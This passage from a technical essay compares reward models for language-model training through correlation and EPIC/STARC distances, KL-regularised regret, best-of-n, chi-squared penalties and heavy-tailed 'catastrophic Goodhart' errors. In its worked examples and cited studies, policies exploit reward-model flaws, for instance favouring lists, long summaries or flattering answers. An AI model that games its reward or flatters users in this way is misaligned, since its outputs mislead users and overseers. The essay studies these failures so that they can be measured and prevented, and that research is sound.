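When a reward model picked the best of 64 candidate summaries, the winner scored 2.21 above an average summary according to that model, but only 1.68 above according to models with other pretraining seeds, or 76% as much. With two candidates the ratio was also 76%. At the other model sizes, and on the assistant dataset, the ratio fell by less than four percentage points between the smallest and largest sets of candidates. If scores are roughly normal, a constant centred correlation of about 0.76 would produce this pattern, and 78% agreement on pairs corresponds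 to a correlation of 0.77. The shortfall under best-of-$n$ could therefore have been predicted from the distance on ordinary reference samples (about 0.34), but not from the models' nearly equal accuracies.

Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further than best-of-$n$, whose KL divergence with 64 candidates is at most 3.2. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per validation prompt every 2,000 training steps and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell during training, especially with a weak KL penalty and between models with different pretraining seeds. Some of this may be because the policy's summaries became more alike, and smaller differences are harder to rank consistently. But quality, as scored by a larger reward model, also fell when the KL penalty was very weak. When they trained the policy on their smallest reward models, the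 average score rose from −0.97 to −0.40 as they lowered the KL coefficient from 0.5 to 0.1, then fell to −1.78 at 0.01.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues have since given a theoretical account of this, proving that the loss from training on an imperfect reward grows with the size of its errors and with $1/\beta$. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, averaging $n$ reward models brings the result towards the ideal at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$. But averaging can't remove errors that all the models share, and Eisenstein and colleagues found several. Averaging five reward models with different pretraining seeds still led to the lists and the long summaries.

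Shared errors also weaken a proposal by Gleave and colleagues for cases without a ground-truth reward, which is to group reward models by distance and trust larger clusters more because several methods produced similar rewards. If all the models in a cluster overrate long summaries, the distances between them can be small on any set of responses, and only human judgements or an independent model would expose the error.

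### Samples from partly trained policies

Because disagreement grows during training, it makes sense to include responses from partly trained policies. These should include policies trained on each of the two reward models, A and B, since a policy trained on A learns to produce text that A overrates and may never produce text that B overrates. This requires some of the training that reward distances are meant to avoid. Short runs reduce the amount, and best-of-$n$ samples from the reference policy are a substitute that needs no training.

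These samples shouldn't replace the reference samples, because a partly trained policy covers a narrow range of text. In the maze, Gleave and colleagues tested two rewards from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method that trains a reward function and a policy together. The policies trained alongside the rewards did well, earning −5.4 and −5.1 per episode, but policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards earned −27.3 and −30.7. The rewards were apparently reasonable for the behaviour of the first policies but wrong elsewhere.

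The Mirage result suggests mixing responses from different sources. For text, one could combine samples from the reference policy with samples from policies at several stages of training on each reward model, or let a trained policy begin a response and the reference policy finish it. Reporting the distance for each source as well as for the mixture helps, because agreement on ordinary answers can otherwise hide disagreement on the trained policies' answers.

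### Rare responses and adversarial search

A developer can also search for text on which two reward models disagree, for instance by changing words in a response to raise one score and lower the other. This can expose flaws that a random sample of practical size would miss. The search takes many evaluations, and its results don't show how often such text occurs. The examples it finds should be left out of the pooled correlation, because otherwise the correlation would depend on how many were found.

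Whether a flaw on rare text matters depends on how long training lasts. Shang and colleagues consider a proxy reward that differs from the ground truth only on a set of responses, by at most $\Delta$. They prove that the policies trained on the two rewards stay within a total variation distance of $\epsilon$ until time $T$ if the initial probability $p$ of the whole set satisfies

$$p \;\le\; \frac{2\,\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}}$$

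Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to any set of responses, and $B$ is the length of the longest feature vector describing a response. Because a response's effect on the policy is proportional to its probability, this holds even when training uses exact gradients, which take every response into account.

The result covers a simple policy with one prompt, fixed features for each response and no KL penalty. Its guarantee also weakens quickly as $T$ grows. With $B = 1$, $\Delta = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, it holds only if the set's initial probability is at most about one in 2 million for $T = 1$, or one in 50 billion for $T = 2$. Even $T = 1$ is a short time. If two equally likely responses score 1 and −1 and have perpendicular features of length 1, the better one's probability rises only from 50% to 72% by then. But the bound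 is a worst case, so rare errors may well stay harmless for longer.

The probability in the proposition is the total probability of the set of responses. Almost any single response of several hundred tokens is extremely improbable, but responses that share a flaw can be common as a group. The lists that Eisenstein and colleagues observed made up 8% of the preference data, so they were probably too common for the proposition to apply.

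Long optimisation can lead a policy to produce text that was rare at the start. In the flattery example, the logit of the good answer initially rises about 50 times as fast as the logit of flattery, so the small distance on reference samples fairly describes how the two models differ early in training. But the KL-optimal policy for A flatters the user 86% of the time.

The closed form gives a rough test for text found by search. A class of responses with reference probability $p$ can dominate the KL-optimal policy if it scores more than $\beta\log(1/p)$ above ordinary responses. At $\beta = 0.05$, a class with a probability of one in a million needs an advantage of only 0.69, while a single string of 50 unusual tokens, each with a probability of $e^{-10}$, needs an advantage of 25. Flaws that many fluent answers could share are therefore more worrying than isolated strings of gibberish.

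### Choosing the prompts

Prompts raise the same problem because developers may collect preference labels on one mix of prompts and then train or deploy the policy on another.

| Source of prompts | What it reveals | What it hides | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the preference data | Agreement on the kinds of request that labellers saw | Kinds of request missing from the labelled data | None |
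| Prompts for training the policy | Differences that will affect training | Requests that arise only after release | None, if already collected |
| Logged user requests | Differences that matter in use | Rare requests and future changes in use | Collection and privacy protection |
| Prompts written to be difficult | Disagreement on suspected weak points | How common those weak points are | Expert time |

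Suppose two reward models have equally spread scores, with a centred correlation of 0.9 on chat prompts and 0.3 on programming prompts. If 90% of the labelled prompts are chat and the rest are programming, the pooled correlation is 0.84 and the distance is 0.28. If the prompts in use are half chat and half programming, the same two models have a pooled correlation of 0.60 and a distance of 0.45.

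One can correct for a known shift by weighting each prompt by how much more common its kind is in use than in the labelled data. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, separate the shift in prompts from the shift in the policy and measure the first by

$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \sqrt{\sum_x \frac{\rho(x)^2}{\rho_{\text{label}}(x)}}$$

where $\rho_{\text{label}}$ is the distribution of labelled prompts and $\rho$ that of prompts in use. In the example, the weights are 0.56 for chat and 5 for programming, so $C_{\text{prompt}}$ is 1.67. Its square, 2.78, is also the factor by which weighting reduces the effective sample size, so 1,000 labelled prompts count as about 360. No weighting can help with a kind of request that the labelled data lack entirely.

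### When most transitions are missing

In control tasks, logged data often include rewards for only a small share of the transitions that a metric needs. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) shows how this affects EPIC. A 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 possible transitions between cells, but an agent that moves one step at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. The usual sample-based version of EPIC adds up the available rewards and divides by the number there would be if none were missing, which in effect counts missing rewards as zero.

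One experiment tested the effect of missing transitions using eight states and a constant reward disguised by random shaping. Canonicalisation should remove the shaping and give the same value in each of 1,000 simulations. The standard deviation of EPIC's canonical reward was 0 with complete data, 2.84 when a third of the transitions were missing, and 7.36 when 77% were missing. DARD was more stable because it mostly uses states close to the transition being canonicalised, but this also makes it sensitive to differences between the transitions in the two samples.

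The Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) averages over the states that actually follow each state in the data. This average alone would leave some shaping behind, so SRRD adds four reward terms that cancel the potentials of those later states. If $M$ is the largest potential and $Z$ the largest unshaped reward, the leftover shaping, relative to the largest possible canonical reward, is at most $M/Z$ for EPIC, $2M/(3Z)$ for DARD and $M/(3Z)$ for SRRD. The proof assumes that the data contain nearly all the transitions the environment's dynamics allow.

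In simulations on 20-by-20 grids, SRRD recognised equivalent rewards at lower coverage than EPIC or DARD. When agents could move only to neighbouring cells, coverage stayed below 10% and EPIC was barely better than correlating the rewards without canonicalisation. Nyanhongo and colleagues also used the distances to identify agents from their reward functions, in seven domains with four kinds of reward each. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 cases and than DARD in 24. In StarCraft II, with the game's own score as the reward, accuracy was 67.4% with EPIC, 69.5% with DARD and 76.5% with SRRD.

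None of these tests involved text, where the sparsity would be far more extreme. With 1,000 prompts and 16 responses to each, there are 16 million possible prompt-response pairs, and only 0.1% of them match a response with its own prompt. Averaging each prompt's scores over all 16,000 responses, with missing scores counted as zero, would give a result close to zero. Subtracting that average would leave the raw scores almost unchanged, with their arbitrary offsets still in place. For whole responses, averaging over only the responses scored for each prompt is enough to fix this. This is simpler than SRRD because there are no later states whose potentials need cancelling.

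### Estimating the distance

Once the sources are settled, the calculation has five steps:

1. Draw $n$ prompts and sample $m$ responses to each, with the same sampling settings as in training.
2. Score every response with both reward models.
3. For each model and prompt, subtract the average of the $m$ scores.
4. Pool the centred scores over all prompts, compute their correlation, and convert it to the Pearson distance.
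5. Draw $n$ prompts from the sample with replacement, keeping each prompt's responses together, and repeat step 4. Do this 1,000 times and report the range of the middle 95% of the results.

The last step is to bootstrap an interval for the distance by resampling whole prompts, because responses to the same prompt aren't independent evidence about how the models compare on other prompts. This takes almost no additional compute because it reuses the existing scores. The interval covers only sampling error, so a badly chosen set of responses can produce a narrow interval around a misleading distance.

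With 1,000 prompts and 16 responses to each, every reward model in the comparison has to score 16,000 responses. Adding another model requires no new responses. By comparison, a single training run by Eisenstein and colleagues on the summarisation task took 20,000 steps with a batch size of 32, which meant generating and scoring 640,000 responses as well as updating the policy. They repeated this for several KL coefficients.

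The average in step 3 is an estimate of the prompt's true mean score, and it includes the response being centred. Subtracting it therefore shrinks the expected variances and covariance by the same factor, $(m-1)/m$ for $m$ responses. This factor cancels in the correlation if every prompt has the same number of responses, but not in the root-mean-square difference, the distance that keeps the reward's scale. Multiplying the mean squared difference by $m/(m-1)$ before taking the root corrects this, increasing the mean squared difference by 7% for 16 responses and 100% for two.

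Both models must use the same responses for the average. If each model's average came from a separate sample of four responses, the extra noise would raise both variances by a quarter without raising the covariance, and a true correlation of 1 would come out as 0.8.

Averaging within-prompt correlations suits GRPO but needs more than two responses per prompt. With two responses, each prompt's correlation can only be 1 or −1. For the summarisation models that agreed on 78% of pairs, the average would be 0.56 instead of about 0.77. With 16 responses and a true correlation of 0.8, the average is about 0.01 too low.

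More prompts usually improve the estimate of the pooled correlation more than extra responses do. Tang and colleagues similarly prove that, when estimating an average reward, no number of responses per prompt can make up for too few prompts. If the pooled correlation is 0.8 and the correlation on individual prompts varies around it with a standard deviation of 0.2, then 1,000 prompts with 16 responses each give a standard error of about 0.007. Doubling the responses per prompt reduces it only to 0.0066, while doubling the prompts reduces it to 0.005. Extra responses are still useful for finding rare text on which the models disagree.

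## What a small distance guarantees about the trained policy

A developer who measures a small distance between two reward models wants to conclude that training on either would give about equally good policies. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance justifies this conclusion for control tasks, by bounding the regret, which is the return lost by optimising the wrong reward function.

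### EPIC's bound and its constant

Let $\pi_A^*$ and $\pi_B^*$ be optimal policies for the rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$, and let $G_A(\pi)$ be the return of a policy under $R_A$. Then

$$G_A(\pi_A^*) - G_A(\pi_B^*) \;\le\; \frac{16\,K\,\|R_A\|_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

The norm $\|R_A\|_2$ measures the size of the reward. $K$ is the largest ratio between how often an optimal policy makes a transition and how often the coverage distribution samples it. If $\pi_B^*$ makes some transition 30% of the time and the coverage distribution samples it 1% of the time, $K$ is at least 30. The bound is tightest when the coverage distribution samples transitions about as often as the two optimal policies make them. Those policies are unknown without training, so broad coverage is the practical choice. With a uniform distribution over all transitions, $K$ is at most $|S|^2|A|$, where $|S|$ and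 $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions.

When the action is a whole response, no later rewards follow, so one can set $\gamma = 0$ and the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ disappears. The difficulty is $K$, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 512 positions give about $10^{2406}$ possible responses. Without a KL penalty, an optimal policy always gives the highest-scoring response. Under a uniform coverage distribution, that response has a probability of about $10^{-2406}$, so $K$ is about $10^{2406}$. For a reward of size 1, the theorem's guarantee would be informative only at distances below about $10^{-2407}$.

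Sampling from the reference policy instead doesn't help much when the optimal policy can pick any response. If the best response has 100 tokens and the reference policy gives each token a probability of one half, $K$ is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$.

The KL penalty limits this ratio. The KL-optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of a response by $e^{r/\beta}/Z$, and $Z$ is at least $e^{r_{\min}/\beta}$, so

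$$\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \;\le\; \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\beta}\right)$$

If scores for a prompt span a range of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is at most $e^{10}$, about 22,000, however many responses exist. For a range of 2, the bound rises to about 500 million.

This $K$ can't be used in EPIC's theorem, because the theorem is about policies that maximise reward alone and its conclusion is false for KL-optimal ones. Take the three-response example with scores (0, 1, 2) and (0, 4, 8) at $\beta = 1$. The theorem bounds the loss by a constant times the EPIC distance, which is zero here, so with any finite constant it would imply that neither policy loses anything under the other's reward. But under the larger scores, the policy trained on (0, 1, 2) averages 5.40, while the policy trained on (0, 4, 8) averages 7.89.

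A distance that keeps the scale does give a bound. Write $J_A(\pi)$ for the average reward under $r_A$ minus the KL penalty, and $J_B(\pi)$ likewise. For any policy, $J_A$ and $J_B$ differ by the average of $r_A - r_B$, because the penalty is the same in both and cancels. Since $\pi_B^*$ does at least as well as $\pi_A^*$ under $J_B$, it follows that

$$J_A(\pi_A^*) - J_A(\pi_B^*) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_A^*}[r_A - r_B] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_B^*}[r_A - r_B]$$

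Centring both rewards changes nothing here, so let $\delta$ be the root-mean-square difference of the centred rewards on reference samples. Tang and colleagues prove that moving from one distribution to another magnifies an average error by at most $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$, where the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is the average of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over responses from $\pi$, minus 1. For the KL-optimal policies above, $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ is at most $\sqrt{22{,}000} \approx 148$, so the regret is at most about $297\,\delta$. To guarantee a regret below 0.1, $\delta$ would have to be below 0.0004. This requirement is no longer absurd, but two separately trained reward models are still likely to differ by far more.

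### Regret relative to what is at stake

Skalse and colleagues object to EPIC's bound even in control tasks, because it scales with the size of the reward function rather than with how much return a policy can gain or lose. A reward function can contain large numbers that hardly affect the return of any policy. If the best and worst policies differ in return by just over 0.1, a policy that falls 0.1 short of the best is almost as bad as the worst, however large the reward function is.

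They therefore divide the regret by the range of returns, $\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)$. They call a metric $d$ sound if this normalised regret is at most a constant $U$ times $d(R_1,R_2)$ whenever $R_2$ ranks policy $\pi_2$ at least as high as policy $\pi_1$. The policies don't have to be optimal, so the guarantee also covers training that stops early, as long as it improved the reward it was optimising. A metric is complete if there is a positive constant $L$ such that, for every two rewards, some such pair of policies has a normalised regret of at least $L$ times the distance.

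STARC metrics are both sound and complete, and EPIC is neither. Gleave and colleagues themselves pointed out that EPIC gives no lower bound on regret. In an environment that moves to a random state whatever the agent does, every policy earns the same return, so the regret is zero for any two rewards. STARC avoids this problem by taking the environment's transitions into account. Skalse and colleagues prove that any two metrics with both properties agree up to constant factors, so they don't expect anyone to improve on STARC substantially.

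For whole responses, the objection to EPIC is easy to answer, because centring removes the prompt offsets that can make the norm large without changing what one policy can gain over another. Centring the rewards under the distribution that supplies the responses makes the Pearson distance between them a STARC metric for this one-step problem, provided every response has positive probability.

The theorems then apply, but they guarantee only that $U$ is finite, and for text it is very large. Suppose reward models A and B both score ordinary responses 1 or −1, equally often, and agree on all of them. They disagree on only one response, which has a reference probability of $10^{-30}$ and which A scores −1 and B scores 2. The distance between them is about $1.5 \times 10^{-15}$. A policy that maximises B alone always gives this response, so its loss under A is the largest possible. $U$ must therefore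 be at least $7 \times 10^{14}$. STARC also ignores positive scale factors so, like EPIC, it cannot give a guarantee for KL-optimal policies.

### The exact regret under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty one doesn't need to bound the regret, because it has an exact formula. The rearrangement that produced the closed form also shows that, for any policy and a given prompt,

$$J_1(\pi) = \beta \log Z_1 - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_1^*)$$

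The first term is the best achievable value. If we train on $r_2$ instead and reach its KL-optimal policy, the loss under the first objective is

$$J_1(\pi_1^*) - J_1(\pi_2^*) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2^* \,\|\, \pi_1^*)$$

This quantity is zero exactly when the two reward models train the same policy, which is the right sense of equivalence for training with a KL penalty. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change it, but multiplying the scores does. The table gives its value for the three-response example, for that example with one reward reversed, and for the flattery example from the discussion of sampling, in which model A overrates a rare kind of answer and B doesn't. The last column divides the regret by $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_1^*)$, which is what a developer gains, under the judging reward, by training on that reward instead of keeping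 the reference policy.

| Judging reward | Reward used for training | $\beta$ | Pearson distance | Regret | Regret ÷ gain from training on the judging reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 2) | (0, 4, 8) | 1 | 0 | 0.52 | 1.6 |
| (0, 4, 8) | (0, 1, 2) | 1 | 0 | 1.34 | 0.4 |
| (0, 1, 2) | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 2.9 |
| (0, 1, 2) | (2, 1, 0) | 10 | 1 | 0.12 | 3.9 |
| B (flattery scores −1) | A (flattery scores 5) | 0.5 | 0.19 | 4.18 | 18 |

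A value above 1 in the last column means that, by the standard of the judging reward and its penalty, the developer would have done better not to train at all. This division follows the spirit of STARC, and the fourth row shows why it is needed. At $\beta = 10$ no reward moves the policy far, so even exactly opposite rewards have a small regret. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) similarly warns that a learning algorithm can do very well on the penalised objective without doing well on reward alone.

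In the first row, the policy trained on (0, 4, 8) gets a higher average reward under (0, 1, 2) than the policy trained on (0, 1, 2), 1.97 against 1.35. It counts as worse because its KL divergence from the reference is 1.47, so the penalty subtracts 1.47 at $\beta = 1$. A developer who uses the penalty only as a precaution against errors in the reward model, and trusts the judging reward completely, wouldn't consider it worse.

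The regret isn't symmetric, as the first two rows show, and KL divergences don't satisfy the triangle inequality. So the regret isn't a pseudometric, and we can't argue that using a stand-in close to the true reward changes distances by at most a known amount. Adding the regrets in both directions fixes only the asymmetry. The sum is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1^*}[r_1 - r_2] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_2^*}[r_1 - r_2]$, which is 1.86 for the first pair of rewards.

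When two reward models are close, the regret is approximately the variance of $r_1 - r_2$ under the trained policy, divided by $2\beta$. For example, with scores (0, 1, 2) and $\beta = 1$, raising the top score to 2.1 produces a regret of 0.0012, and raising it to 2.2 produces 0.0049, about four times as much. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a bound of the same form, in which the regret is at most the mean squared error of the estimated reward divided by $\beta$, provided the estimate is never below the true reward. If the errors are bounded, adding a large enough constant to each prompt's estimated scores always meets this condition, though it makes the squared error larger. Both formulas use the error on the trained policy's own responses.

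The identity behind the formula already appears in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), which showed that training a language model with a KL penalty amounts to minimising its divergence from the KL-optimal policy. Theorists use the regret to measure how quickly an algorithm learns. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, bound it for a learner whose class of reward functions is too simple to contain the true one. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) studies the same kind of gap when sampled responses are selected with a proxy reward and scored with the true one. In each case, one reward is the truth and the other is an estimate of it. Nobody appears to have proposed the regret as a distance between two arbitrary reward models, although it would suit the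 purpose.

### Estimating the regret from reference samples

In principle, one can estimate the regret using only responses from the reference policy. For each prompt, one samples $m$ responses and scores them with both models. For each model, one then weights the responses in proportion to $e^{r/\beta}$, with the weights summing to 1, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* does for a single reward model. The two sets of weights approximate $\pi_1^*$ and $\pi_2^*$. The KL divergence between them, multiplied by $\beta$, estimates the regret for that prompt, and one averages these estimates over prompts. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) estimates the best achievable value, $\beta \log Z$, by averaging $e^{r/\beta}$ over reference samples.

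The estimate is noisy because a few responses can have most of the total weight. Weighting reduces the effective number of samples from $m$ to about $m/(1+\chi^2)$. In the flattery example, the KL-optimal policy for A flatters 861 times as often as the reference policy. There $1 + \chi^2$ is 741, so 8,192 samples count as about 11.

The main danger is that a sample contains no flattering answers, which is nearly always the case with a sample of 16. The estimated regret is then exactly zero instead of 4.18. A sample of 8,192 should contain about eight flattering answers, and even an unlucky one with only four would give an estimate of 3.8. *Accelerating RL* mainly considers rewards of 0 or 1, where the problem is milder because every correct answer has the same weight. With a learned reward model and $\beta = 0.05$, a response that scores one unit higher than another gets 485 million times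 the weight, so the estimate would often depend on the single top-scoring response. A distance based on correlation is much more stable because it doesn't follow the policy that far.

### What correlation guarantees

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a correlation and ask how far a policy can move before the correlation stops being informative. Their theorem concerns a proxy reward, on which the policy trains, and a true reward. The two have a correlation $\rho > 0$ on the behaviour of a base policy, which for language models is the reference policy. Let $g_{\text{proxy}}$ and $g_{\text{true}}$ be a new policy's improvements over the base policy, each in units of that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. Then

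$$g_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(g_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Suppose both rewards are rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. Subtracting $\rho$ times the true reward from the proxy leaves a residual that is uncorrelated with the true reward under that policy and has mean 0 and variance $1-\rho^2$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, moving to the new policy can raise the residual's average by at most $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$. Any proxy improvement beyond that amount must come from the true reward.

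Laidlaw and colleagues define the correlation without centring the rewards. For language models, the theorem also holds with centred rewards. Both policies answer the same prompts, so a constant added to all of a prompt's rewards cancels when we calculate one policy's improvement over the other.

In the three-response example, the KL-optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ improves the proxy by 0.83 standard deviations and has a $\chi^2$ of 0.75. The true reward is then certain to improve if its correlation with the proxy exceeds 0.27. At $\beta = 0.25$ the policy moves further from the reference policy, and the correlation must exceed 0.54 to guarantee improvement.

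Best-of-$n$ sampling is a convenient test because its $\chi^2$ has a simple formula, $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$, as long as no two responses tie. The table assumes normally distributed scores and lists all gains in standard deviations. The guaranteed gain is for a correlation of 0.8, and the next column shows the actual gain at that correlation if the two rewards are jointly normal.

| $n$ | Proxy gain | $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | Guaranteed true gain | Actual gain if jointly normal | Correlation needed to guarantee any gain |
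|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.69 | 0.19 | 1.41 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 5.59 | −1.26 | 1.87 | 0.91 |

The guaranteed gain peaks early and turns negative at $n = 22$, while the actual gain keeps rising. For large $n$, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ grows roughly like $\sqrt{n/2}$ and the proxy gain only like $\sqrt{2\log n}$, so the guaranteed gain eventually becomes negative at any correlation below 1. For Eisenstein and colleagues' summarisation reward models, which have a correlation of about 0.77, this happens soon after $n = 16$, yet summaries picked by one model from 64 candidates still scored well under the other models.

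The theorem's pessimism is justified, though, because its bound has to cover cases where the proxy's errors fall on exactly the outputs that optimisation favours. The flattery example is such a case. The correlation between A and B on reference samples is 0.93. For the KL-optimal policy trained on A, the theorem permits a fall in B of up to 2.37 standard deviations, and the actual fall is 2.33. Someone who knows only the correlation can't distinguish this case from the jointly normal one.

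### Replacing the KL penalty with chi-squared

The theorem suggests subtracting a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the reward during training, instead of the KL divergence. The two penalties differ most on text that the reference policy rarely produces. KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so a response that has become 1,000 times as likely contributes 6.9 each time the policy gives it, compared with about 1,000 for $\chi^2$.

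Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on a language model, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. They tried a range of penalty coefficients, with five random seeds for each. The table shows the median true reward at the best coefficient for each penalty.

| Policy | True reward | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no training | 16.37 | 0.00 |
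| Trained without a penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| Trained with a KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| Trained with a $\chi^2$ penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

Training without a penalty reduced the true reward by 7.21, so some penalty is clearly needed. The $\chi^2$ penalty beat KL by only 0.13, about half the variation between seeds with the KL penalty, though the results with $\chi^2$ were more consistent. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose the best coefficients using the true reward, which a developer can't normally do. Their true reward is itself a reward model, and they didn't train on it directly because they found that a policy could exploit it too with enough optimisation.

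For a single response, comparing what two policies write is equivalent to comparing the situations they reach. In longer tasks the two comparisons differ, because small changes at each step can add up. In a simulation where the policy doses insulin, the best KL penalty on individual actions left the true reward slightly below the base policy's (−73.4 against −72.6, in thousands). A $\chi^2$ penalty on the states and actions the policy reached raised it to −47.6. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distinction to matter for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

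### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can give no protection when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. If scores under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, some policies combine an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

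We can construct such a policy by raising the probability of scores above a high threshold $t$ to $c/t$, while keeping relative probabilities the same above $t$ and below it. The average score rises by at least about $c$, because a fraction $c/t$ of responses now scores above $t$. Suppose the probability of a score above $t$ was originally $1/t^3$, and let $c = 10$. With $t = 1{,}000$, the policy gives responses scoring above $t$ 1% of the time, the average score rises by 15 and the KL divergence is 0.15. With $t$ at one million, it gives them once in 100,000 responses, and the average score still rises by 15, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003. If scores were normally distributed, a divergence that small could raise the average by at most 0.024 standard deviations.

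Almost all the responses are the same as before, so the true quality hardly changes if the high scores are errors. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The closed form also fails because $Z$, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference policy, is infinite, so no KL-optimal policy exists and the exact regret is undefined.

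This can happen even when the Pearson distance is small. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus an independent error that has this kind of tail and one tenth of the true reward's standard deviation. The correlation is 0.995 and the distance is 0.05, but the error is still heavy-tailed because rescaling a distribution doesn't change how its tail falls. Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem still holds, because it needs only finite variances. In the example, $\chi^2$ is about 100,000 for the first policy and 100 million for the second, so a $\chi^2$ penalty would rule out both.

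The outcome is much better when the tails are light. Kwa and colleagues prove that the KL-optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as $\beta$ goes to zero if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit.

They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one based on Pythia-1.4B and Starling-7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by the chat version of Llama-7B. The scores looked approximately normal, except that Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scores highly. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by less than 0.03, which is far from the catastrophic case.

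Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and Kwa and colleagues think errors in practice are probably not independent of quality. They also tested only two fairly small models. A developer can exclude heavy tails by capping the scores, which also limits how far the KL-optimal policy can raise the probability of any response. Capping wouldn't have helped in the flattery example, where no score exceeds 5.

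## How language reward models have been compared with one another

Most comparisons of reward models for text use a rank correlation or the share of response pairs that two models put in the same order. They rarely use the metrics designed for comparing rewards. There appears to be no published EPIC or DARD distance between two reward models for text, though one could easily have gone unnoticed in an appendix. A 2025 paper on toxicity does report STARC scores for text reward models, but its formula leaves out a step that matters for language. Yu and colleagues list all three metrics in their general survey of reward models, and *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes EPIC-like distances and STARC as ways to evaluate language-model rewards more reliably.

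### From correlation to agreement

These statistics are easier to compare once they are on a common scale. Take two responses to the same prompt, and let $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ be the differences between their scores under reward models A and B. The models agree about the pair if the two differences have the same sign. If the differences are jointly normal with mean zero and correlation $\rho$, then

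$$P(\text{agree}) = \frac12 + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

This is because the two differences, once rescaled to have variance 1, behave like the projections of a randomly pointing arrow onto two axes in a plane, where the angle $\theta$ between the axes satisfies $\cos\theta = \rho$. The projections have opposite signs exactly when the arrow points into one of two wedges, each of angle $\theta$. All directions are equally likely, so the models disagree on a share $2\theta/2\pi = \theta/\pi$ of pairs.

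The Pearson distance $D$ equals $\sin(\theta/2)$, so the models disagree on a share $(2/\pi)\arcsin D$ of pairs, or about $0.64\,D$ when $D$ is small. Halving a small distance therefore roughly halves the number of disagreements. This is one reason to prefer the square root in EPIC's formula, since $1-\rho$ doesn't have this property.

Two rank correlations are common in this literature. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders, and Spearman's correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. The table converts between the measures for normally distributed scores.

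| Pearson correlation | Pearson distance | Pairs in the same order | Kendall's τ | Spearman's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.59 | 60% | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 67% | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 80% | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 86% | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| 0.95 | 0.16 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.95 |

A correlation of 0.9 sounds like near-identity, but it leaves the models disagreeing on one pair in seven.

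The conversion from correlation to agreement can be badly wrong when scores aren't normally distributed. If A scores three responses 0, 0.1 and 10 and B scores them 0.1, 0 and 10, the correlation is 0.9998, which converts to 99% agreement, but the models order only two of the three pairs the same way. The conversion gives too low a figure when one model's scores are much more spread out on some prompts than on others. In the earlier example of two reward models that rank everything identically but have different spreads on one of two prompts, the pooled correlation is 0.77, which converts to 78% agreement instead of 100%. It is safest to report both the correlation and the agreement rate.

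### EPIC on image rewards

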